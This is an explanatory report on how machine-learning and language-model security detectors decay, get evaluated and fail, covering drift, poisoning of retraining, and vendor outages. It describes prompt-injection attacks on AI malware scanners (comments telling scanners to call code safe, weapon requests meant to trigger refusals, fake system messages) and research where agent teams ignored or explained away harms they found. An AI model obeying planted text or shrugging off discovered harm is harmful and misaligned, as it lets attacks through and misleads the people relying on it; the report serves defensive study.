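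The verdict on an unchanged file sometimes changes. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) rechecked the malicious apps in a large Android collection against current antivirus results. Antivirus products no longer flagged 1,108 of the 21,359 malicious apps from 2017, or about 5%. For apps from most other years, the share was below 1%.

Some drift comes from ordinary changes, as when Android gains new functions, developers change their tools, or companies install new software. Malware authors deliberately cause much of the rest. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, an Android trojan that scrambles its manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. *Trident* (2026) cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. As a result, the malware that reaches victims tends to be malware that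 current detectors miss.

It is hard to predict how quickly a detector will get worse, because malware authors respond to scanners, whereas Android's developers don't change the system to defeat a particular one. Barbero and colleagues note that malware authors can change their behaviour suddenly when defences improve. A product that got worse slowly when few people used it might get worse faster once it became popular enough to be worth evading.

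New kinds of normal network traffic can cause false alarms, whereas new malware mostly leads to missed attacks. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *CADE* that anomaly-based intrusion detectors rely on their training data to cover every kind of normal traffic. If a company adopts a new video-call service, the detector may flag the service's harmless traffic as an attack.

### Tests that learn from the future

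Published malware detectors have reported F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 stays closer to the lower of precision and detection rate than an ordinary average would. If precision is 0.9 and the detection rate is 0.5, F1 is about 0.64, while the ordinary average is 0.7.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that such scores were commonly inflated. Researchers often shuffle their files and split them at random into training and test sets, so the model can train on files newer than those it is tested on. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split is likely to put at least one member of every family into the training set. A detector in use has to deal with families that did not exist when it was trained.

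The extended version, Kan, McFadden and colleagues' *TESSERACT* (2024), measures the effect with 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. It tests Drebin, a simple linear model, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that reads the same features. With the apps split at random into training and test sets, their F1 scores were 0.85 and 0.84. When the models were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following four years, their scores averaged 0.50 and 0.49 over that period.

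Kan and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training file must be older than every test file.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and harmless files must come from the same dates. Otherwise the model may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by noticing functions that did not exist when the malware was written.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in actual use.

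The third rule, that test sets contain a realistic share of malware, can matter as much as the first. A version of Drebin trained mostly on malware scored 0.80 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.39 when 10% were, because the lower share of malware reduced its precision. But the realistic share is uncertain. Estimates for Android range from about 6% to 16%, and Barbero and colleagues found no authoritative figure for Windows programs or PDF files. A regulator who adopted this rule would have to choose the share, and that choice would partly determine every vendor's score.

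To summarise performance over time, Kan and colleagues use the area under time (AUT). The tester divides the test period into *N* equal slots, such as months, and calculates a score for each. If *F*(*k*) is the F1 score in slot *k*, then:

AUT = [1 / (*N* − 1)] × the sum, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1, of [*F*(*k*) + *F*(*k* + 1)] / 2

This is the trapezoid rule, which averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. If a detector scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 in four successive quarters, the averages of neighbouring scores are 0.925, 0.85 and 0.75, so the AUT is 2.525 / 3, or about 0.84. A detector that never made an error would have an AUT of 1.

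A steady score of 0.84 would give the same AUT as this falling one, so a buyer also needs to see the scores for shorter periods. Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first year after training, 0.51 in the second, and 0.39 in each of the next two. Scores for the last few months may understate performance because the collection has fewer apps from then.

F1 also doesn't show the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data from about 10% to 55%, its four-year AUT only rose from 0.50 to 0.51. But it missed 10,409 malicious apps instead of 13,251, and raised 12,053 false alarms instead of 3,201. A bank and a small charity might reasonably choose different versions, but a rule that set a minimum AUT would treat both versions as equivalent.

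### Twelve years of Android apps

Haque and colleagues built LAMDA, a dataset that covers a longer period. It contains 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015, and about 37% are malicious. The researchers trained several models on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing, and never updated the models. The results below are for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

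| Test apps from | F1 | Malicious apps missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The model missed far more malware over time, while its false alarm rate fell by half. A customer who judged it by its alerts would have seen fewer mistakes each year and might have thought it was improving.

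The size of the decay is less certain than its direction. The starting score is a little too high because the model was trained on apps from 2014 and then tested on apps from December 2013, which breaks the first TESSERACT rule. The later averages give every year equal weight, although the collection has only 794 malicious apps from 2024 and 23 from 2025. Scores also dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again in 2024. Wrong labels are probably not the main cause of the decay, since it appeared regardless of how many antivirus products had flagged the test malware.

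Detectors decay more slowly on other datasets. On API Graph, an older set of Android apps that ends in 2018, LightGBM's F1 fell from 86% to 67% within two years of training and then levelled off. Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files than in Android apps. If every vendor had to retest at the same interval, some products would therefore be tested too late and others too often.

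### Recognising unfamiliar files

Vendors can slow the decline by finding the files that their model has little basis for judging. The model's probabilities are a poor guide to which files these are, because they must add up to one across the classes it knows. The model can therefore rate a file "99% harmless" even if it resembles neither known malware nor known harmless software.

Transcend, a system from 2017, compares each new file with earlier files of the class that the model has assigned it to. It needs a measure of how unusual a file is for its class, such as how close the file lies to the model's boundary between malicious and harmless. It then calculates a p-value:

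*p* = (number of earlier files in the class that are at least as unusual) / (number of earlier files in the class)

Suppose the model calls a file harmless, and only 20 of 1,000 earlier harmless files were at least as unusual as this one. Then *p* is 0.02. If that is below the threshold for harmless files, Transcend rejects the verdict and holds the file for an analyst.

The original method was too slow for large collections because it retrained the model once for every training file. Barbero and colleagues estimated that it would need 1.9 years of processor time on their data. One version of its successor, Transcendent, took 11.5 hours. They tested Transcendent with the Drebin detector on Android apps from 2014 to 2018, following the TESSERACT rules. Without rejection, Drebin became worse than random guessing in under a year. With rejection, two of Transcendent's three versions kept F1 above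 0.8 for two years on the verdicts they accepted. Drebin had misclassified as harmless all of the malware that these two versions rejected.

The gain depends on having analysts to examine the rejected files. Transcendent rejected a manageable average of about 26 apps a day, but this was roughly a fifth of the apps in the test. A vendor that receives hundreds of thousands of files a day could not examine a fifth of them by hand. The scores also exclude rejected files, so a vendor could improve its reported F1 by rejecting more difficult files. Results from a test that allows rejection should therefore include how many files the tool rejected and what happened to them.

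CADE looks for files from families that are missing from the training data, and also explains why they look unfamiliar. A neural network compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers, and its training pulls files of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. CADE then measures the distance *d* from a new file to the centre of each class. It compares *d* with the median distance *m* of that class's training files:

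score = |*d* − *m*| / MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how much the training files' distances vary. CADE flags the file as drifted if its score is above 3.5 for every class. To explain the result, it looks for the few features that most affect the file's distance from the nearest class. An analyst can then see whether the file is a new kind of attack or a harmless program that uses a new function.

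A drift detector is itself a trained model, and its own accuracy can fall when the changes are larger than those its designers tested. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' tests on Android malware and network attacks, the drift detector CADE had an average F1 of at least 0.96 for finding drifted samples. On a security company's Windows malware, it scored 0.95 when trained on 10 families and tested on 160 new ones. Its F1 was lower in Haque and colleagues' tests, at 0.89 on API Graph and 0.44 on LAMDA, where its false alarm rate was 17%.

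### Retraining as a way in

Eventually the vendor has to retrain the model to handle the new files. The usual method is active learning, in which experts label the most informative new samples for the retraining. *Trident* describes this method as effective but slow and expensive.

Some systems save labour by letting the model label new files itself. DroidEvolver, an Android detector that works this way, held steady for most of a two-year test by Barbero and colleagues, then deteriorated in the last four months because training on its own mistakes had led it to make more. *ADAPT* (2025) reports better results with a newer method of machine labelling, which also works with human labels.

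Retraining can be poisoned even when the labels are correct. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) simulates a vendor that picks out the most unfamiliar files, labels them accurately and adds them to the training data. The attacker plants a backdoor by adding a trigger, here a fixed set of unusual features, to harmless programs and submitting them. Analysts correctly label the programs as harmless, and the trigger enters the training data with them. Selecting unfamiliar files for training makes this easier, because the attacker only needs to make the submissions look unfamiliar.

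In one Android test, adding up to 50 features to malware got 72% of it past the classifier without any poisoning, and 88% after the vendor retrained on 4,000 poisoned apps. With larger changes, nearly all the malware got through even without poisoning, so poisoning made little difference. The simulation also favours the attacker, because every file the vendor added in retraining was poisoned.

The attacker's malware also had to stay off the list of the 500 most unfamiliar files, which analysts would examine, so a stronger attack was sometimes less successful. Large changes that fooled the classifier could make the malware look so strange that CADE flagged it, and adding more poisoned files could have the same effect. But attacks on Windows malware succeeded much more often when Yang, Lie and Papernot built Transcendent on an ordinary neural network instead of one trained like CADE's.

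### Can an updated detector also be robust?

Regular updates and adversarial training each address one problem, but most studies test them separately. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tests them together on AdvDA, a detector designed to adapt to drift with few labelled files. AdvDA turns each Windows program into an image and trains a neural network on older files and a small number of recent ones. It also trains the network to make its internal descriptions of old and new files hard to tell apart, so that what it learned from the old files still applies to the new ones. The researchers updated AdvDA with 500 labelled files each month and tested it on the next month's malware, from August to December 2024.

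The researchers considered two attackers. One knows the model completely and uses its gradient to slightly change every pixel of the image. The other sees only the model's score for each file and uses the program MalGuise. MalGuise reroutes function calls inside the malware and inserts instructions that have no effect, so the malware still works. For each attack, they trained defended versions of AdvDA on altered files.

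| Training of the detector | Strong pixel attacks that succeeded | MalGuise attacks that succeeded | Malware caught without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Weak pixel changes to old and recent files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Strong pixel changes to old and recent files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise changes to recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise changes to old and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

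Training on weak pixel changes reduced the success of weak pixel attacks from 100% to 3.2%, but three quarters of the stronger ones still succeeded. Detectors trained against MalGuise attacks remained defenceless against pixel changes, and training on pixel changes did not consistently protect against MalGuise.

MalGuise's results are a better guide to practical risk than the 100% figures, because MalGuise produces a working program and changing pixels does not. The better defence against it was to train on altered copies of recent malware. This cut MalGuise's success rate from 12.9% to 5.1% with almost no loss of detection, and each monthly update took only 46 minutes, up from about 15. Including the old malware as well took more than 18 hours and cut ordinary detection by more than half.

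These success rates cover only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught before the attack, which Li and colleagues describe as the most confidently detected files. Even without an attack, the undefended AdvDA missed about 30% of the next month's malware at false alarm rates of 0.5% to 2%. One reason is that malware changes quickly. Between 27% and 50% of the malware families in each month's data had been absent the month before. The harmless files had no dates, so the study could not measure how harmless software changes over time, and the detector might raise more false alarms in practice.

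### A certificate for one version

A detector's certificate covers the version the assessor tested, on the date of the test. If the vendor updates the model monthly, by December a certificate from January covers a model that is eleven updates old. The latest model may be better at catching new malware, but it may also have lost some of its resistance to evasion or learned from poisoned files, and the January test could not have revealed either problem.

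A regulator could require customers to keep using the certified version until an assessor has approved the next one. The certificate would stay accurate, but the tool would get worse over time. Drebin's average score fell from 0.72 in its first year to 0.51 in its second, even though the software had not changed. If vendors could instead release any update under the old certificate, the tool would stay current, but nobody outside the company would have checked the model that customers are running.

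The conflict is milder for software security. An assessor can examine how a vendor signs its updates, controls access to its training data and fixes vulnerabilities, and those findings can stay valid through many updates if the vendor keeps following the same procedures. A detection rate, however, applies only to the model and period tested. It is therefore easier to certify that a tool is secure as software than that it will keep catching attacks, and regulators may be tempted to settle for certifying its security.

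Assessors could also certify the updating process, including how the vendor chooses files for labelling, screens them for poisoning and tests each new model before release. This would address some causes of bad updates, but a careful process can still produce a detector that misses a new malware family.

Testing every update would not fully solve the problem either, because under the first TESSERACT rule, a fair test of how a model will perform after release needs files that appear after release. On release day, an assessor can only test the model on the most recent files that its developer did not use for training, or look at how the vendor's earlier models performed over time. A certificate could report monthly detection and false alarm rates for each earlier version, with and without updates, and carry an expiry date based on how quickly the versions without updates got worse.

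## What changes when the tool is a language-model agent?

The detectors described so far use a fixed procedure to score a file or traffic record. A language-model agent chooses which evidence to collect, decides when it has enough, and writes a verdict, which some agents can then act on. Attackers can therefore try to mislead the agent with words, and it can also reach a wrong conclusion by searching in the wrong place.

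### One alert, from log to action

Suppose someone is looking for hidden pages on a company's web server by requesting thousands of URLs that may not exist. The server returns errors, and a detection rule raises an alert. An agent reads the alert, then searches the company's central log store for other activity from the same source. It may also check the source against an outside database of known malicious addresses. It closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst with a written explanation. Some systems also let it block the source.

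The attacker's text can enter at the first step, because the attacker chose the web addresses in the requests and the server copied them into its log. Each further search can bring in more. If the alert concerns a suspicious email, the attacker wrote the subject and the body, and if it concerns a program, everything in the file.

How much harm that text can do depends on what the company allows the agent to do.

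| Permission | What an attacker could gain by misleading the agent |
|---|---|
| Read logs and advise | An analyst receives wrong advice |
| Query outside services | Confidential details from the logs leave the company inside a query |
| Close alerts | The attack continues and nobody looks at it |
| Write exclusions for detection rules | Later attacks of the same kind raise no alert |
| Block addresses or lock accounts | Legitimate users lose access |
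| Run commands | The attacker may control every computer the agent can reach |

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) uses several language models in a structured workflow that is not fully autonomous, so people keep some control. A prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) has a control layer that restricts it to read-only actions and logs every decision. This protects the company's machines, but the prototype still recommends whether to close each alert. Even a read-only agent can therefore let an attack through if the company follows its advice automatically.

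### Text addressed to the analyser

Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, explains why prompt injection works. A typical scanner sends the model a single block of text containing an instruction to act as a malware analyst, a question about whether a file is dangerous, and the file itself. The model cannot reliably tell where the scanner's instructions end and the file begins, so it may follow a sentence in the file as an instruction. Cohen, a researcher at the software-security company JFrog, compares this to SQL injection, in which text from a user is run as a database command.

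Text is easy to hide in code because programmers can put it in comments, which the computer skips when it runs the program. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Socket's explanation of one such case. The malware began with a comment that had no effect on how the program ran, but a scanner that fed the start of the file to a language model would include it.

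Some malware authors use this space to ask AI scanners to classify their code as safe. The Hacker News (2025) reported on a package in npm, the public repository of JavaScript code, that contained a sentence telling AI scanners to forget everything they knew because the code was legitimate. Users had downloaded the package nearly 19,000 times since February 2024, though there is no evidence that the sentence helped it spread. Koi Security's scanner, which looks for attempts to manipulate AI tools, flagged the package because of the sentence.

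Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early malware prototype, which its author named Skynet, that also failed. It contained instructions for the model to act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 ignored these instructions and continued the analysis.

Later attempts were more successful. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces the technique through 84 samples from four malware families, which Cisco's Talos research group collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The first family, FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control of a computer, but a comment at the top of the code describes it as only a prime number generator. Over 15 months, Talos found an identical comment in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors. In tests, the best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour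 in about 35% of runs.

Other malware authors try to stop the model from answering. In June 2026 SC Media reported Socket's findings on Hades, a campaign of malicious Python packages. The malware began with a request for help making biological and nuclear weapons, probably so that the model would refuse to continue. StepSecurity found an instruction in the same campaign for any model to report the package as clean. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a similar request for nuclear weapons advice in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine.

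Cohen tested whether refusals can hide malware. The test file came from the related Shai-Hulud campaign and opened with text about classified weapons documents. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and identified both the planted text and the malicious code. Claude blocked the analysis however Cohen submitted the file. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but Gemini blocked the response when Cohen called it through the programming interface that an automated scanner would use.

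Some of the blocked models had begun to describe the suspicious code when a guardrail, a separate safety filter on the model's input and output, replaced the analysis with a refusal. None had judged the file harmless, but a scanner that treats "no answer" as "nothing found" would still pass it. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that one user got a "Chat paused" message from Anthropic's Fable on the Hades file, which fits Cohen's result but was not a controlled test.

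Attackers have also tried to make agents abandon their work by faking failures in the agents' own systems. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses Mac malware that the company links to North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks and crashed processes. SentinelLABS does not report testing whether the messages work. ESET mentions a cruder trick, an npm package that repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times to fill a model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once).

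These tests show that planted text can work against some configurations, but they do not measure how often it has let malware into a company. Researchers mostly learn of the attempts that somebody caught. Planted text is also a risk for the attacker, because a scanner that looks for it can treat it as a sign of malice. Fetterman argues that such text is always detectable because the model must be able to read it. That seems too strong, because a scanner with access to the text must still recognise unfamiliar wording as an attempt at manipulation.

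Cohen advises developers to put the file inside clearly marked boundaries and tell the model that everything within them is evidence. This helps against planted instructions but isn't guaranteed to work, and the Gaslight malware imitates such boundary markers. Marking boundaries doesn't help with refusals, because a guardrail checks the whole input, including text inside the boundaries. Cohen advises treating a refusal as no result and sending the file to a person, a sandbox (an isolated computer where the file can run safely) or a conventional scanner. Socket found that conventional detection methods still worked on Hades.

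Prompt injection does not fit neatly under either secure software or effective detection. The vendor's model and code may be exactly as released, yet an outsider has changed the output without authorisation, so a rule that protects the integrity of outputs would cover a false clean verdict. A refusal is harder to fit under that rule because the guardrail worked as its maker intended. But the model has still failed to catch the attack, so a detection test should count the refusal as a miss unless another part of the tool catches the file.

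### How well agents investigate

Benchmarks of defensive work differ in how much of the investigation they leave to the model. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) supplies the evidence, either a report of what malware did in a sandbox or a published threat report, and asks multiple-choice questions about it. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's two scores, one that gives credit only for choosing exactly the correct options and one that gives partial credit for overlap with them.

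In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) require the model to find the evidence itself. They recorded attacks in a Microsoft cloud environment with 57 tables of logs, linked related items into graphs, and used the graphs to generate 7,542 questions. Each question provides one item as background, and the model must find another. A model that answers well can follow a trail through logs, but every question implies that there is something to find, and an analyst facing an alert usually doesn't know whether there is.

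*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tests that decision on two small sets of alerts, one with 50 real attacks and 50 false alarms, the other with 5 real attacks and 30 false alarms. GPT-5 was nearly perfect at recognising false alarms and did well on attacks, while weaker models did clearly worse. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5. The second set also has so few attacks that a single miss would lower the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

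The most realistic of these tests gave much worse results. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded activity through a working log system. Each agent received one alert and had to search for all other information before closing or escalating the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from an attack.

The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent's work, all with the same underlying model:

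- make a few searches and answer at once
- let each search result guide the next search
- run several separate investigations and take the majority verdict
- reach a verdict, then review and revise it
- reach a verdict, then write and answer questions that check it

They each missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* supplied the relevant traffic recording with each alert, so the difference in results may be largely due to the need to find the evidence, though the models and data also differed.

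Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, a second runs the searches, and a third looks for evidence against the proposed verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The fourth, the judge, either decides between the first and third agents or orders more searches. It requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate one. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. It did almost as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, scoring an F1 of 0.952 against 0.958.

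The attack alerts in this sample were unusually easy to separate from the rest. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, better than AIDA on both counts. Nobody could have known to write that script in advance, but the sample provides little evidence about the harder case in which one rule fires on both attacks and legitimate activity. The five standard methods did badly even on this easy sample, which makes their results more worrying.

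The sample also consists almost entirely of alerts about an intruder's scans, and only two alerts concern an attempt to gain higher privileges. If an agent missed both, its detection rate would fall by less than one percentage point. Scans are common, and most do not lead to a successful attack. An agent that escalated every failed attempt at the operations centre described earlier would send analysts more than 6,000 alerts a day.

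Results from very small tests deserve even less weight. The read-only prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* caught every attack in its test, while a set of fixed rules caught 75%. The test had only six alerts, so the two results differed by one alert.

Field data, such as customers' grades for the alerts from Microsoft's agent, don't include the attacks the agent missed. A benchmark with known answers can show how many attacks an agent misses, so a buyer needs both kinds of evidence.

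### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent may invent a finding, for example by citing a log entry that doesn't exist. A simple program can catch this by looking up every record the agent cites. It is harder to catch an agent that cites a real search but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

Tsegai and colleagues found many errors of that second kind. When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five standard methods closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The agent treated the empty result as evidence that the activity was harmless, although it may have searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Four of the methods also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, although closing it ends the investigation.

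Agents can also change their verdicts without learning anything new, often by reinterpreting evidence they already had. Asking these tools to check their own work made them less reliable. The method that reviewed its own verdicts corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones, while the method that wrote its own checking questions corrected 25 and introduced 132.

Replacing the underlying model can change the results again. Many security tools call a model that another company maintains, and that company may adjust the model or its guardrails for reasons unrelated to malware. Cohen expects the results of the Shai-Hulud test to shift as companies tune their guardrails. A scanner could lose its ability to read certain malicious files even if its vendor changes nothing. By contrast, the vendor controls the monthly retraining discussed in the last section.

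A vendor could ask the model's maker for a version that won't change, and rerun its tests before moving to a new one. The tests would have to access the model the same way the product does, since Gemini's chatbot and its API gave different results on the same file.

### Can people catch the errors?

Although human review is the obvious safeguard, analysts who see only escalated alerts can correct false alarms but not missed attacks. With the standard methods in Tsegai and colleagues' test, at least 91 of the 225 attack alerts would never have reached these analysts.

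Analysts could also check a random sample of closed alerts, which would quickly expose a poor agent but would be a slow way to find the few attacks that a good one misses. For the best of the standard methods, a sample of 100 closed alerts would include about eight from the attack. AIDA closed about 1,017 alerts, seven of them wrongly, so roughly half of all samples of 100 would contain no mistake. In a company where attacks are rarer, the sample would have to be much larger to find a mistake.

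People who review an agent's verdicts may also accept them too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. The agent's written explanations are supposed to help analysts inspect and overrule its verdicts, but a finding of "no related activity" can sound convincing even if the agent ran only one badly chosen search. Reviewers therefore need to see which searches the agent ran and what each returned. A company could test its analysts by adding verdicts it knows are wrong to the review queue and counting how many they reverse.

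Research cited by Tsegai and colleagues found that analysts miss attacks and grow tired of escalations as alerts multiply and context stays incomplete. Companies buy agents to relieve this workload, so a rule requiring a person to recheck every verdict would remove much of the benefit, and the checks might become a formality.

### Can agents check one another?

A cheaper idea is to have other agents do the checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of agents behave as safely as a single agent using the same model. The tasks were software and consulting work, not security operations, but one resembles alert sorting. The agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.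 No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between missed cases and unnecessary treatment.

In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. The researchers compared five of Anthropic's Claude models on this task and a second one, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much worse the teams did than single agents.

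| Model | Fewer sepsis cases caught | More misinformation among recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A vendor that upgraded its agents to a better model could not have used either result, or tests of the model alone, to predict how the team of agents would behave on a different task.

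Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Averaged across models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

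That analysis is suggestive but not conclusive. Another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour and was given the outcome of each run, which could have biased its labels. The researchers told it to support every label with a quotation, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The researchers also tried to close the gap by having agents review one another's work, assigning a separate reviewer to each programmer, and making the manager approve everything. None of these measures worked reliably, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped some models but not others. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not work on the sepsis task.

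Putting one agent in charge of the finished program's safety, and letting it change any file, helped more. Teams with such a lead caught 26 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the basic team. A written statement of the safety requirements added 15 points on its own, apparently by making the agents more cautious, and the two together added 32. The combination was also the most reliable remedy on the news task, although with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap.

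AIDA's results are consistent with this. Its judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and reversed no correct ones, and in a smaller test F1 fell from 0.952 to 0.895 when the judge was removed. Like the safety lead, the judge had the authority to decide, and it could also demand new evidence. A rule that only required "review by a second agent" would allow the review arrangements that proved unreliable in Srinivasan and colleagues' tests.

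But giving one agent broad authority conflicts with the case for limiting permissions. In a security tool, the lead agent would read text written by attackers, so if it could also change anything, a successful prompt injection could do more damage. AIDA suggests a compromise. Its judge has authority over the verdict and can order more searches, and neither power requires control of the company's machines.

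## What happens when the security tool itself causes the outage?

A security tool with enough control over a computer to block an attack can also disable the computer by mistake. In the best-known case, the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows machines on 19 July 2024.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, the program that runs on customers' computers, receives two kinds of content. Its AI models arrive with new versions of the sensor, which CrowdStrike releases in stages, and customers can stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike sends rules for detecting new attack techniques separately, through the cloud, so that they reach every computer quickly. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the company did not release these rules in stages.

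The July update contained rules about named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of them crashed Windows:

1. In February 2024, a new version of the sensor introduced a template for such rules. The template defined 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. The early rules all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. The sensor therefore never needed the missing value.
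3. One of the July rules required a specific match in the 21st field. The program that checks rules before release assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values, and approved the rule.
4. The sensor looked for a 21st value and read past the end of the list into invalid memory. No code checked whether the value existed. The sensor was running in the kernel, so the error crashed the whole machine.

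CrowdStrike had tested the template, but its 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in the 21st field. Four earlier rules had worked on customers' machines in March and April, adding to the company's confidence. Each sensor version also passes Microsoft's certification tests, but those tests use the rule files that exist at the time of testing, not ones CrowdStrike writes months later.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was much greater than that share suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

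Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not repair those that had crashed. According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, the fix was to start each machine in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and delete the file. Microsoft published instructions and scripts and assigned hundreds of engineers to help. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

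The fault was in how CrowdStrike handled an update, not in an AI model. The company describes the update's rules as "separate and distinct" from the sensor's AI. But the AI models are part of the same privileged program, and vendors are under pressure to update them quickly too because they need frequent retraining.

Neither a software-security rule nor a detection test would necessarily have caught the problem. The file came from CrowdStrike, so nobody had violated its integrity. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* argues that attackers could not have used the flaw to run their own code or gain privileges, so a duty to fix exploitable vulnerabilities might not have applied. A detection test would have measured how many attacks the sensor caught, and the sensor was detecting attacks normally until it crashed.

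### A machine-learning detector that blocked websites

A later outage did involve a machine-learning tool. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a list of features that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes to keep up with new bots. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled the list with duplicates, taking it from its usual 60 or so features to more than the software's limit of 200.

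Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software, and they failed differently (Cloudflare, 2025). The newer version crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The older one kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers' rules against bots blocked many real people. A monitor that detected only crashes would have missed the second problem.

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. The system produced a new list every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The main outage lasted about three hours and ended when the engineers installed an earlier list. The model was not at fault here either. The software around it could not handle a bad input file, and nobody had expected the company's own systems to produce one.

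### When a false alarm triggers the response

A security tool can also cause an outage while working as designed, if it acts on a wrong verdict. On 2 February 2026, an outside supplier of file reputation data wrongly listed a harmless file as malicious. Products from the security company SentinelOne, which used that data, raised alerts in several regions. SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026) reports that the products also cut machines off from the network for some customers who had turned on automatic enforcement. SentinelOne corrected the listing and set all its software agents to allow the file. The incident lasted about four hours.

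In July 2026, after Apple released a macOS update, SentinelOne's AI engine began wrongly flagging parts of the operating system as malware, including the login window and the App Store. N-able's *Known Issue* (2026) says this made the affected Macs unstable, and advises IT firms to postpone Apple's update. This is a form of drift in which harmless software changed but the model did not. SonicWall's *Capture Client* describes the remedy as a list of exclusions for the known files, followed by a new version of the agent. The exclusions identify exact files, so they would not help if Apple's next update changed those files again.

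Ordinary false alarm rates don't reflect this risk because a test set usually counts each distinct file once. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless file in a million has a false alarm rate of 0.0001%. But if that file is part of the operating system, a company with 10,000 computers could get 10,000 false alarms in one morning, and an automated response could take every computer offline. A vendor could also report a rate that weights each file by the number of computers it runs on.

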